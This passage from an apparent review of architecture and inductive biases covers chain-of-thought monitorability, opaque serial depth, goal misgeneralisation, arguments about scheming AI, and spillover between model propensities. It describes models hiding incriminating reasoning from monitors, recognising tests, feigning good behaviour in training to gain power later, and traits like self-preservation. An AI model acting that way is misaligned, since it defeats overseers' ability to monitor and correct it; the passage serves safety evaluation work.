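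An average loss says nothing about which predictions improved. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the two 7-billion-parameter models token by token on the same texts. For each token $x_i$ they computed

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

which is positive when the hybrid gave the actual next token a higher probability. The average was 0.038 for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 for function words such as "the" and "of". These correspond to probabilities about 3.9% and 2.4% higher. The advantage nearly vanished when the token completed a phrase that had already appeared in the text, and it was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

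Li and Merrill then built short tests with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word that depends on it. The hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role or which object had which property, and the transformer was better at choosing the right closing bracket. These are the strengths one would expect from recurrence and attention, and they persist at 7 billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. But the differences are small shifts in probability, whereas on toy tasks an architecture can fail completely.

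The ability to track state may not explain the hybrid's advantage. Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on program-like text with up to 128 reassignments of variables. A hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed nearly perfect, while one without them fell to 36% accuracy at the longest setting. In the study on ordinary data, however, the two versions were almost identical at 1 billion parameters (0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without). Tracking this kind of state therefore seems to contribute little to the average loss, and two models can have nearly the same loss even when only one of their designs reliably supports a given skill.

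Later training can also change which model does better. Merrill and colleagues applied part of Olmo 3's recipe for turning a base model into an assistant to the hybrid. The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU (73.6 against 69.1) but scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Olmo 3 scored 23.5. This doesn't show that hybrids reason worse in general, because the developers designed the recipe for the transformer and the hybrid's scores were also sensitive to the software settings used to run it.

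Teney and colleagues cite studies by Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) and Gregor Bachmann and colleagues (2023) as evidence that architecture can matter less as models grow. This evidence concerns performance more than which rule a model learns when several fit the data. None of the studies described here tests whether large transformers and large hybrids trained on identical data learn the same rule in such cases.

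### Is there one best bias?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that one general preference for simplicity suits most real data, which comes close to saying that data and scale can make up for any design. If they could, researchers would have little reason to look for better inductive biases. The main evidence against this view comes from experiments in which Teney and colleagues adapted a transformer to one task at a time.

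The method works in two stages. The first trains the transformer's weights on most of the data and trains the curves that replace its non-linear functions on a held-out part. On algorithmic tasks, eight models with different seeds share the same curves, so the curves can't become tailored to one set of weights. The second stage freezes the curves, discards the weights and trains a new model from scratch, so any improvement must come from the altered design.

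The altered transformers learned two to three times faster on four-digit addition and nested arithmetic. On some tasks they also nearly eliminated the variation between seeds, which had been large for the standard transformer. Teney and colleagues see this variation as a sign that the data fit more than one rule and that the architecture's preferences don't suit the task. When the preferences suit the task better, more seeds lead to the same solution.

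The method also made a transformer with ALiBi better at copying longer lists, though it did not solve the problem. The researchers trained the model's weights on lists of up to 10 tokens but adjusted the curves on lists of up to 15, so part of the improvement may reflect information about longer lists that reached the model through the curves.

Few gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and those that did were mostly between closely related tasks, such as addition with digits in normal and reversed order.

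On language, by contrast, the differences were small. Accuracy at predicting the next token in simple children's stories changed by between −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points at most model sizes, and the largest gain was 2.4 points. The advantage was largest early in training and then shrank. Gains were somewhat larger on code than on natural language. Designs adapted to one text dataset worked about as well on the others, and attempts to improve on softmax attention brought no gain.

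These findings support Goldblum and colleagues for text and count against them for algorithmic tasks. A closer look at what "simple" means accounts for much of this. The length of the shortest program for a function depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*, a standard theorem says that the lengths differ by at most a constant:

$$|K_U(f) - K_V(f)| \le c$$

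The constant *c* is the same for every function *f*. Suppose that *c* is 30 bits, and that one rule takes 40 bits in *U* and 70 in *V*, while a competing rule takes 60 bits in *U* and 50 in *V*. Which rule is simpler then depends on the language. But in both languages, either rule is far shorter than a memorised table of a million labels.

Architectures that all prefer compressible functions can still favour different short rules, as recurrent networks and transformers do with parity. A model trained on ordinary text can lower its loss by learning a huge number of regularities, so differences on a few of them hardly affect the average loss, but on a task with a single rule, the same difference can determine whether the model succeeds.

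It is still unclear whether one architecture could suit several algorithmic tasks at once. Teney and colleagues adapted each design to a single task, so their method did not reward versatility. They suggest adapting one set of curves to many tasks together, which would show whether the loss of generality is unavoidable.

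## What can a safety evaluator infer from the architecture alone?

A safety evaluator often has to judge how a model will behave on untested inputs. Knowing the architecture can help, but only some claims about architectures hold for every possible set of weights. Others depend on the data, the task or the training run.

### Limits, forecasts and measurements

| Kind of claim | Example | What it depends on |
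|---|---|---|
| Proven limit | A model with a *b*-bit state can reproduce at most 2^*b* different texts from memory | The design, and the absence of any outside memory |
| Forecast for a class of tasks | Transformers make errors soon after the training length on tasks that have no C-RASP program | How training behaves, which lengths the training data include, and the format of the task |
| Measured regularity | LSTMs learn to count from a single pair of strings | The task, the dropout rate, the number of layers and the seed |

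Only proven limits hold regardless of the training data. No prompt, fine-tuning or random seed can get a recurrent model past the limit on copying. But these limits are often narrower than they sound. The limit on copying disappears if the model can reread the text, and the limit on tracking five objects depends on an unproven conjecture and doesn't rule out success at any particular length. A limit is also only reassuring if the harmful behaviour requires an ability the model lacks.

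Forecasts are mainly useful for deciding where to look for failures. Measured regularities are even weaker evidence, because they may not hold for a model trained on different data or with different settings. An evaluator who wants to rely on a regularity has to measure it again on the model being evaluated.

### How much reasoning can stay unread?

Developers monitor AI agents' chains of thought for signs that the agents intend to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this method as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Part of the case for it rests on a proven limit of the transformer architecture. Information can return from the last layer to the first only through the tokens that the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through text.

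Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. They describe a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, for example, or apply a function such as the exponential to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is

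$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \in C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes with weights θ, *C* ranges over circuits that compute the same function, and *P* ranges over the paths in each circuit. Using the shallowest circuit avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, since otherwise a giant lookup table could replace a long calculation.

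People can read some values in a model's computation, such as the prompt and the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any function that computes one of these values from the readable values before it, so it measures the longest serial computation between readable points. Work done in parallel adds little depth, because a circuit that adds 1,024 numbers in pairs, for example, needs only ten levels.

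One small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer needs one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second needs one multiplication, two rounds of addition to combine four numbers, and one ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

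The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight transformers from Google, treating every token as readable:

| Model | Layers | Bound for *T* tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
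| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Text length has little effect because most layers use sliding windows of fixed size. Only ten layers of the largest model attend to the whole text. Each of them sums over all *T* tokens twice, once to normalise the attention weights and once to combine the values, so together the ten layers contribute the term 20 log₂ *T*.

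The researchers also released a program that calculates a bound on a model's depth from its code in seconds. For Gemma 3, its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth. However, the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers (28, compared with Gemma's 48) and a much shorter maximum text length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

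For other designs, they derive how the bound grows with the number of layers *L*, the dimension of the vectors *D* and the number of tokens *T*:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |

In a recurrent model, a path can go up through at most *L* layers and right through at most *T* tokens. Each move takes about log *D* serial steps, because it involves sums of *D* products. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If nobody can read those vectors, all $T_{\text{cot}}$ reasoning steps form one computation with no readable intermediate results.

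These formulas lead to very different numbers. Doubling the context from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens raises log₂ *T* from 16 to 17, so the bound for Gemma 3 27B goes from 11,642 to 11,662, an increase of 20. For a recurrent layer of width 4,096, the same doubling adds

$$65{,}536 \times \log_2 4{,}096 = 65{,}536 \times 12 \approx 786{,}000$$

if constants are ignored. A thousand latent reasoning steps through a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would give a bound of about 11.7 million.

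### Why a low bound doesn't guarantee readable reasoning

All of these figures are upper bounds, and the real depth can be far lower. For a recurrent network that has learned the shell game, the bound grows in proportion to the number of swaps, but a circuit can compute the same answers in far fewer levels by combining swaps in pairs. A high bound therefore allows long hidden reasoning but doesn't show that it happens. A low bound restricts the model, but nobody knows how many levels a harmful plan would need, and 11,662 may be enough for some plans.

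The choice of which values count as readable has an even larger effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone, and whether training pushed the text towards human language with few other incentives. Reinforcement learning on hard problems adds another incentive, because it rewards text that helps the model reach the answer whether or not people can follow it. If a 10,000-token chain of thought stopped being readable, the bound for Gemma 3 27B would rise from 11,662 to about 117 million without any change to the architecture.

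Even when a task requires written reasoning, the text may not faithfully reflect what led to the answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. This doesn't contradict the depth argument, because following a hint takes so little serial computation that a model doesn't need to write it out.

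Those percentages may also overstate the problem. Exame describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence a model's written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

### A rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to reduce the amount of judgement involved. They propose a version called NLS depth, in which the model's output at some point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

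- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The output still consists only of tokens from that original vocabulary.
- Developers haven't altered the model to treat the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own internal vectors.

An evaluator can check these conditions before training starts, using the architecture, the training recipe and the deployment plan. But the check can't detect whether ordinary reinforcement learning has made the chain of thought unintelligible, because such training doesn't affect the result. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using NLS depth alongside direct tests of how well people or other models can monitor the reasoning.

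The later depth bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490. Most of the difference comes from the counting rules. The later calculation uses gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do the work of several simpler ones, and a 32-bit value can hold two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers. Depth figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they follow the same counting rules.

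Among open-weight models, NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token). If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double only every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning would increase depth far more than many years of scaling would.

The measure can also flag harmless computations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight transformer, repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 levels. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so hidden planning can't take place there. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

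Testing what a model can do without writing anything down measures more directly what an evaluator wants to know, but the results depend on how the test draws out the ability. If the evaluator puts too little effort into this, a model may fail because it isn't trying or is hiding what it can do. Heavy fine-tuning may teach the model an ability it lacked. These tests also require a trained model, so they come too late to inform the choice of architecture.

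### The tension between state tracking and oversight

The design that makes recurrent networks good at state tracking also lets them run long computations that nobody can read. A transformer that has to write out each intermediate state to do the task well leaves a record that a monitor can read.

Linear recurrent networks partly avoid this conflict. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba and DeltaNet raise depth only moderately, because their step-by-step calculation can be done in parallel with the same result. For example, merging two DeltaNet updates with 128-dimensional keys involves sums of 128 products, which take about eight levels to compute. Doubling the text therefore adds about eight levels per layer rather than hundreds of thousands. Kimi K3 still has considerably more depth per layer than ordinary transformers, which the researchers find somewhat concerning.

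The conflict is strongest for non-linear networks. The tanh that lets such a network correct small errors in its state also prevents it from merging consecutive updates. Adding even one of the non-linear layers that Mishra and colleagues suggested for hybrids would make the depth bound grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Looping a transformer's layers also adds unread computation, since each loop adds the depth of the repeated block. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information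 there.

It is unclear whether the architecture caused this decline. Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth may have contributed, but they also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better prediction of text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. The study describes its measures as imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

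### Bounding the states a model can reach

For a simple linear recurrence, an evaluator can calculate every state that the model could reach under a given range of inputs. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applied this idea to a small classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. It reads up to 64 words and updates a state of eight numbers:

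$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector for word *t*. Unlike in Mamba, the matrices *A* and *B* are the same for every word. Suppose that someone changes each entry of each word vector by at most δ. Let $r_t$ be the largest change that this can cause in any entry of the state, and let $\|A\|$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of *A*. Then

$$r_t \;\le\; \|A\|\, r_{t-1} + \delta \|B\| \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; r_t \;\le\; \delta\|B\|\,\frac{1-\|A\|^t}{1-\|A\|}$$

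If $\|A\|$ is below 1, this bound never exceeds $\delta\|B\|/(1-\|A\|)$, however long the text. Thapliyal trained one classifier with a penalty that kept $\|A\|$ at about 0.999 and another without the penalty, for which $\|A\|$ was 1.091. After 64 words, the fraction in the formula is about 62 for the first classifier and 2,900 for the second. After 5,000 words, it would be about 990 for the first and 10^190 for the second.

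(Thapliyal presents $\|A\| < 1$ as the exact threshold for a bound that doesn't depend on length, but it is only a sufficient condition. A matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has $\|A\| = 1.5$, yet the effect of any change still dies out.)

With δ = 0.0001, the calculation proved that no allowed change could alter the label for 59% of the comments the first classifier had labelled correctly, and for 41% of those the second had. But a change of this size is smaller than the typical distance between a word and a misspelling of it, so the guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary typo. When δ was 20 times larger, the figures fell to 13% and zero.

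The guarantee also limits memory. With $\|A\| = 0.999$, at most 0.7% of any difference between two states remains after 5,000 steps. Chung and colleagues proved that perfect state tracking in a linear layer requires some differences to survive unchanged, so no linear layer can meet the guarantee's condition and also track a state indefinitely.

The proof doesn't apply to models with gates that depend on the input, such as Mamba, or to models with attention. Thapliyal also built a larger state-space detector for prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It did well on prompts fixed in advance but was vulnerable when attackers adapted to it. A linear classifier that used the average of the word vectors detected the fixed prompts at least as well.

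### An agent that runs 100 times longer than its tests

Suppose an agent edits files for a company. It must never change a locked file, and the owners lock and unlock files while it works. In testing, it completed 50-step tasks without changing a locked file, and the company now wants to run it for 5,000 steps. If each step adds 200 tokens, the text will reach a million tokens, compared with 10,000 in testing.

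If an agent relies only on the text in its context, its architecture suggests some risks. For example, if the agent uses a transformer with 60 layers that all have sliding windows of 1,000 tokens, an evaluator can be sure without running a test that information travels at most about 60,000 tokens, or 300 steps. Every test fits within that range, but in a 5,000-step run the original instructions soon fall outside it and can then affect the agent only if later text repeats them.

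A transformer with full attention can attend to the whole text, but it has to find the latest message about each file. This is the memory-cell task, which has no C-RASP program, so errors on longer runs are likely. Attention to the right token may also be diluted, because there are 100 times as many other tokens.

A linear recurrent network could track in its state which files are locked, but small errors might build up. The state must also be large enough, since recording whether each of 10,000 files is locked can take up to 10,000 bits. A hybrid could use either method, and its architecture doesn't determine which one it learned.

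Tools can remove much of this difficulty. If the agent can check a file's status just before each edit, it doesn't need to remember old messages about that file. If it can't, it could keep a written list of locked files, update it after each message and reread it before each edit. Each step then needs only the list and the latest message. The text of the list also doesn't drift, as a stored vector can. But if the agent fails to record a lock, or drops one when it shortens its notes, the list stays wrong until something corrects it.

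The form of an agent's memory also matters for oversight. According to Sheffield and colleagues, written notes, text summaries and tool calls don't raise the NLS depth of a run above that of one forward pass at the maximum context length. If the agent instead stored internal vectors and read them back at each step, an unread computation could continue through the whole run. Using the Gemma 3 27B bound, its depth could reach 5,000 × 11,662, or about 58 million.

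Written notes help only if the monitor can use them well. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra as the monitor missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The evaluator should therefore test the company's monitor both with and without the chain of thought.

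Short tests alone would need to be very numerous. Suppose that the company wants at least a 90% chance of completing a run without a violation, and that every step has the same independent probability ε of causing one. Then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{5{,}000} \ge 0.9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \le 0.000021$$

An agent with ε = 0.001 would pass 95% of its 50-step tests but complete only 0.7% of the 5,000-step runs. To show with 95% confidence that ε is low enough, the evaluator would need about 142,000 steps without a violation, or roughly 2,850 short tasks. Twenty-nine full-length runs without a violation would give the same confidence in the 90% figure and take almost the same number of steps. The full-length runs also don't require assuming that step 4,000 is as safe as step 40, which the evidence on length generalisation gives good reason to doubt.

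These runs should use the same tools, notes and summaries as the deployment. Some should include a file that its owner locks at step 20 and that the agent has no reason to edit until step 4,800. Others should include rapid changes to the same file. Both cases are worth testing because transformers made errors on long gaps and on frequent updates in the flip-flop experiments.

The evaluator should also change an entry in the agent's notes during some runs. If the agent acts as though the entry were unchanged, it is getting the information from somewhere else, so the notes are a poor guide to its decisions. If the company later retrains the model, even with the same architecture and data, the new version needs its own tests, because a different random seed can lead the model to learn a different rule.

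## Does architecture predict a model's goals and dispositions in new situations?

The company in the last example can test its agent on locked files, but not on every situation the agent will meet. If some architectures made certain goals or habits more likely among models that do equally well in training, an evaluator could predict behaviour in untested situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as an open problem. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, AISI asks which choices of optimiser or architecture most strongly bias a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. It adds that most current explanations of OOD failures were devised after the fact and could not have predicted them.

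The biases described so far concern functions such as counting, copying and tracking a state. Words like "honest" or "power-seeking" describe behaviour at a higher level, and each covers many different functions. For example, a coding assistant might learn in training to report failed tests. If users always checked the results themselves, "report every failure" and "report the failures that users would notice anyway" would fit the training data equally well. The architecture affects how reliably the assistant can find a failure 50,000 tokens back in its log. Following either rule requires that ability, and nothing obvious about attention or recurrence favours one rule over the other.

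Architecture can still affect behavior indirectly. An assistant with a small recurrent state may fail to report an error because it has lost the details, which looks like dishonesty to the user. Evaluators need to distinguish dishonesty from memory failure, because more memory would fix only the memory failure.

### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for agents that learn from rewards. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible in unfamiliar surroundings. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the training rewarded. Most of the failures on longer inputs described in earlier sections are capability failures. The experiments with two rules come closer to goal misgeneralisation, because a model that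 always moves the first auxiliary is competently following the wrong rule.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin in random locations. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

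To make "pursuing a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through the game:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is optimising some reward *R*, and the second is its probability if the agent is a mechanism *d* that optimises nothing. The η terms measure how plausible each reward or mechanism is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but the first probability is higher than the second on average. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. In the coin experiment, the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is hard to say what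 "the agent's goal" was.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so raw success rates are misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But adding such variety requires someone to think of the relevant variation beforehand.

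Langosco and colleagues argue that when a substitute goal is available throughout training, the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. Their experiments don't compare architectures, but in one of them an agent learned to follow colour rather than shape. They trained it to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.

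### Predicting goals from an agent's training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a much larger scale. They trained convolutional networks to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. They tested the resulting 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

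The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. The researchers gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, and predicted that an agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. The prediction was right for about 90% of the pairs not used to compute the scores, although nothing in training required consistent choices between two objects.

Agents also continued to value features of their first-stage object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

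Brown and Young's model reproduces these effects with only ten hidden variables per agent, compared with 4.8 million weights in the network. An object with features φ has the value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where *w* holds the ten variables and the matrix *S*, which is the same for all agents, describes how quickly each feature gains value and which features the agents confuse. Training on an object moves *w* until that object's value reaches a target, 1/τ. Starting from $w_0$, the result is approximately

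$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi$$

Suppose that *S* is the identity matrix, the target is 2 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. A red ring is now worth 1, so a second stage of training on red rings has only 1 more to add, half to each feature:

| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
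|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The twice-trained agent prefers a black cross (value 1) to a black ring (value 0.5), although its most recent training was on rings. An evaluator who knew only about the last training stage would have predicted the opposite.

When the researchers estimated *S* from agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. It therefore forecast OOD behaviour, though only in a very small environment. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so most of the predictive power comes from knowing which objects an agent was trained on.

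Architecture would affect the matrix *S*, which partly reflects which features the network picks up easily. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, and they note that this agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks. But the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues preferred colour. The two studies used different shapes, colours and mazes, and a thin diagonal line may be harder to recognise than a cross. Still, predicting that convolutional networks prefer shape would have given the wrong answer for the yellow gem. Brown and Young used a single architecture, so they couldn't separate its contribution to *S* from that of the images.

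### Do most goals lead to scheming?

The most worrying case for advanced AI is a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a model a schemer. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own training and is somewhat better than humans.

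The coin experiment's remedy may not work on a schemer. Levels with randomly placed coins penalise an agent that just runs to the right, but a schemer that recognised those levels as training would collect the coins anyway, so training would not penalise its real goal. Testing has the same weakness, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Much of the debate about scheming is therefore about what training favours rather than what tests reveal.

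One of the main arguments for expecting scheming is a counting argument. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to do it, including acquiring gold coins, proving theorems, or nearly anything else on a large enough scale. The goals that produce good training performance without scheming are much more specific.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. They point out that a parallel argument would imply that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet trained networks usually do well on new data from the same source, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with simple rules.

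The disagreement is easier to see if the number of goals and the preferences of training are separate factors. Suppose that $N_s$ goals make a model a schemer and $N_n$ goals make it perform well without scheming, and that training gives each kind of goal an average probability of $\bar w_s$ or $\bar w_n$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_s}{N_n} \times \frac{\bar w_s}{\bar w_n}$$

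If there are 1,000 times as many scheming goals as non-scheming ones and every goal is equally likely, the odds of a schemer are 1,000 to 1. But if a function's probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest description, and schemers take ten more bits to describe on average, each scheming goal is about 1/1,024 as likely as a non-scheming one and the odds are about even. Nobody knows the ratio of goals or their relative probabilities for a real model, and the ratio depends on how finely one divides up the goals.

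The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments. One condition is that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and the dispute is largely about whether this holds. Carlsmith himself warns that counting goals can mislead if it ignores how strongly training selects among them. Belrose and Pope's parallel is good evidence that inductive biases can outweigh a huge difference in numbers, but it doesn't show that they do so in favour of honesty. Engineers chose today's networks partly because they generalise well, and networks generalised less well when Mingard and colleagues changed how they drew the initial weights. So the count alone is very weak evidence for scheming, and success on ordinary test data is weak evidence against it.

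Carlsmith also considers a version of the argument that depends on the path of training. Training changes a model in small steps, so it may end at whichever high-scoring goal is nearest to the model's current one. If there are ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of a house, the nearest is probably Chinese. Likewise, the nearest high-scoring goal may be a scheming one because there are so many scheming goals. For example, a model that wants gold coins during the current task might come to want them for all time.

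He gives three reasons for doubt. First, each small step has to improve the model's score, and it's unclear whether becoming slightly more of a schemer does. Second, earlier training has already moved the model close to the intended goal. For example, a model whose goal is to get round gold objects needs only a small correction to pursue gold coins instead. Third, scheming goals may be clustered far from the model's current goal, because a model with goals only about the current task would have to acquire goals about the distant future to reach any of them. In that case, the nearest goal that scores well is probably not a scheming one.

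The simplicity argument gives schemers a different advantage, which is that training can pick a very simple goal from the many that would lead to scheming. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small, because every capable model needs detailed concepts of things like honesty and human values, whatever its goals. A schemer would be simpler only in how its goal refers to those concepts. He expects the extra work of scheming to outweigh this, since a schemer has to work out how good performance serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to escape.

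None of these arguments depends on whether a model uses attention or recurrence. Architecture is most likely to matter through the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this reasoning a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure and making them reason in text that people can read. That would be easier with an architecture that allows little serial computation outside the text. It would make scheming harder or more visible, whatever goals the model has.

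### Training one trait changes others

Researchers can measure dispositions in current language models without settling whether those models have goals. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied propensities, which are stable tendencies in behaviour such as flattery or power-seeking. They increased one propensity at a time in three models and measured how this changed 23 others, an effect they call spillover. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before the training that makes it an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

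They used four methods to bring out a trait, though not every method on every model. These were an instruction in the system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a score for the trait as the reward. Another language model scored all the answers from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is

$$S(A \to B) = \text{score}_B(\text{after raising } A) - \text{score}_B(\text{before})$$

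on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 and measures them in standard deviations.

Some of the spillover was worrying. Fine-tuning the models to be cooperative raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on this scale, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. The table shows how well various methods predicted the spillover. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put all the effects in the right order, and 0 means they contain no information about the order.

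| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 at best |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to bring out no particular trait | 0.34 |
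| Correlations between traits in human psychology | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
| The spillover in the opposite direction, from *B* to *A* | 0.18 |

The top result cannot show that similar architectures generalise alike. The Qwen3.5 models and Nemotron 3 Ultra are hybrids, and if Nemotron-3-Super has the same basic design as the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, all three models in the study are hybrids, with no plain transformer for comparison. Two of the three also share their pretraining, since one was made from the other.

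The agreement may also come from the data, since all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, and such answers contain incidental cues. If the answers that demonstrate cooperation are also blunt, every model may become blunter. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of the data from those of the model.

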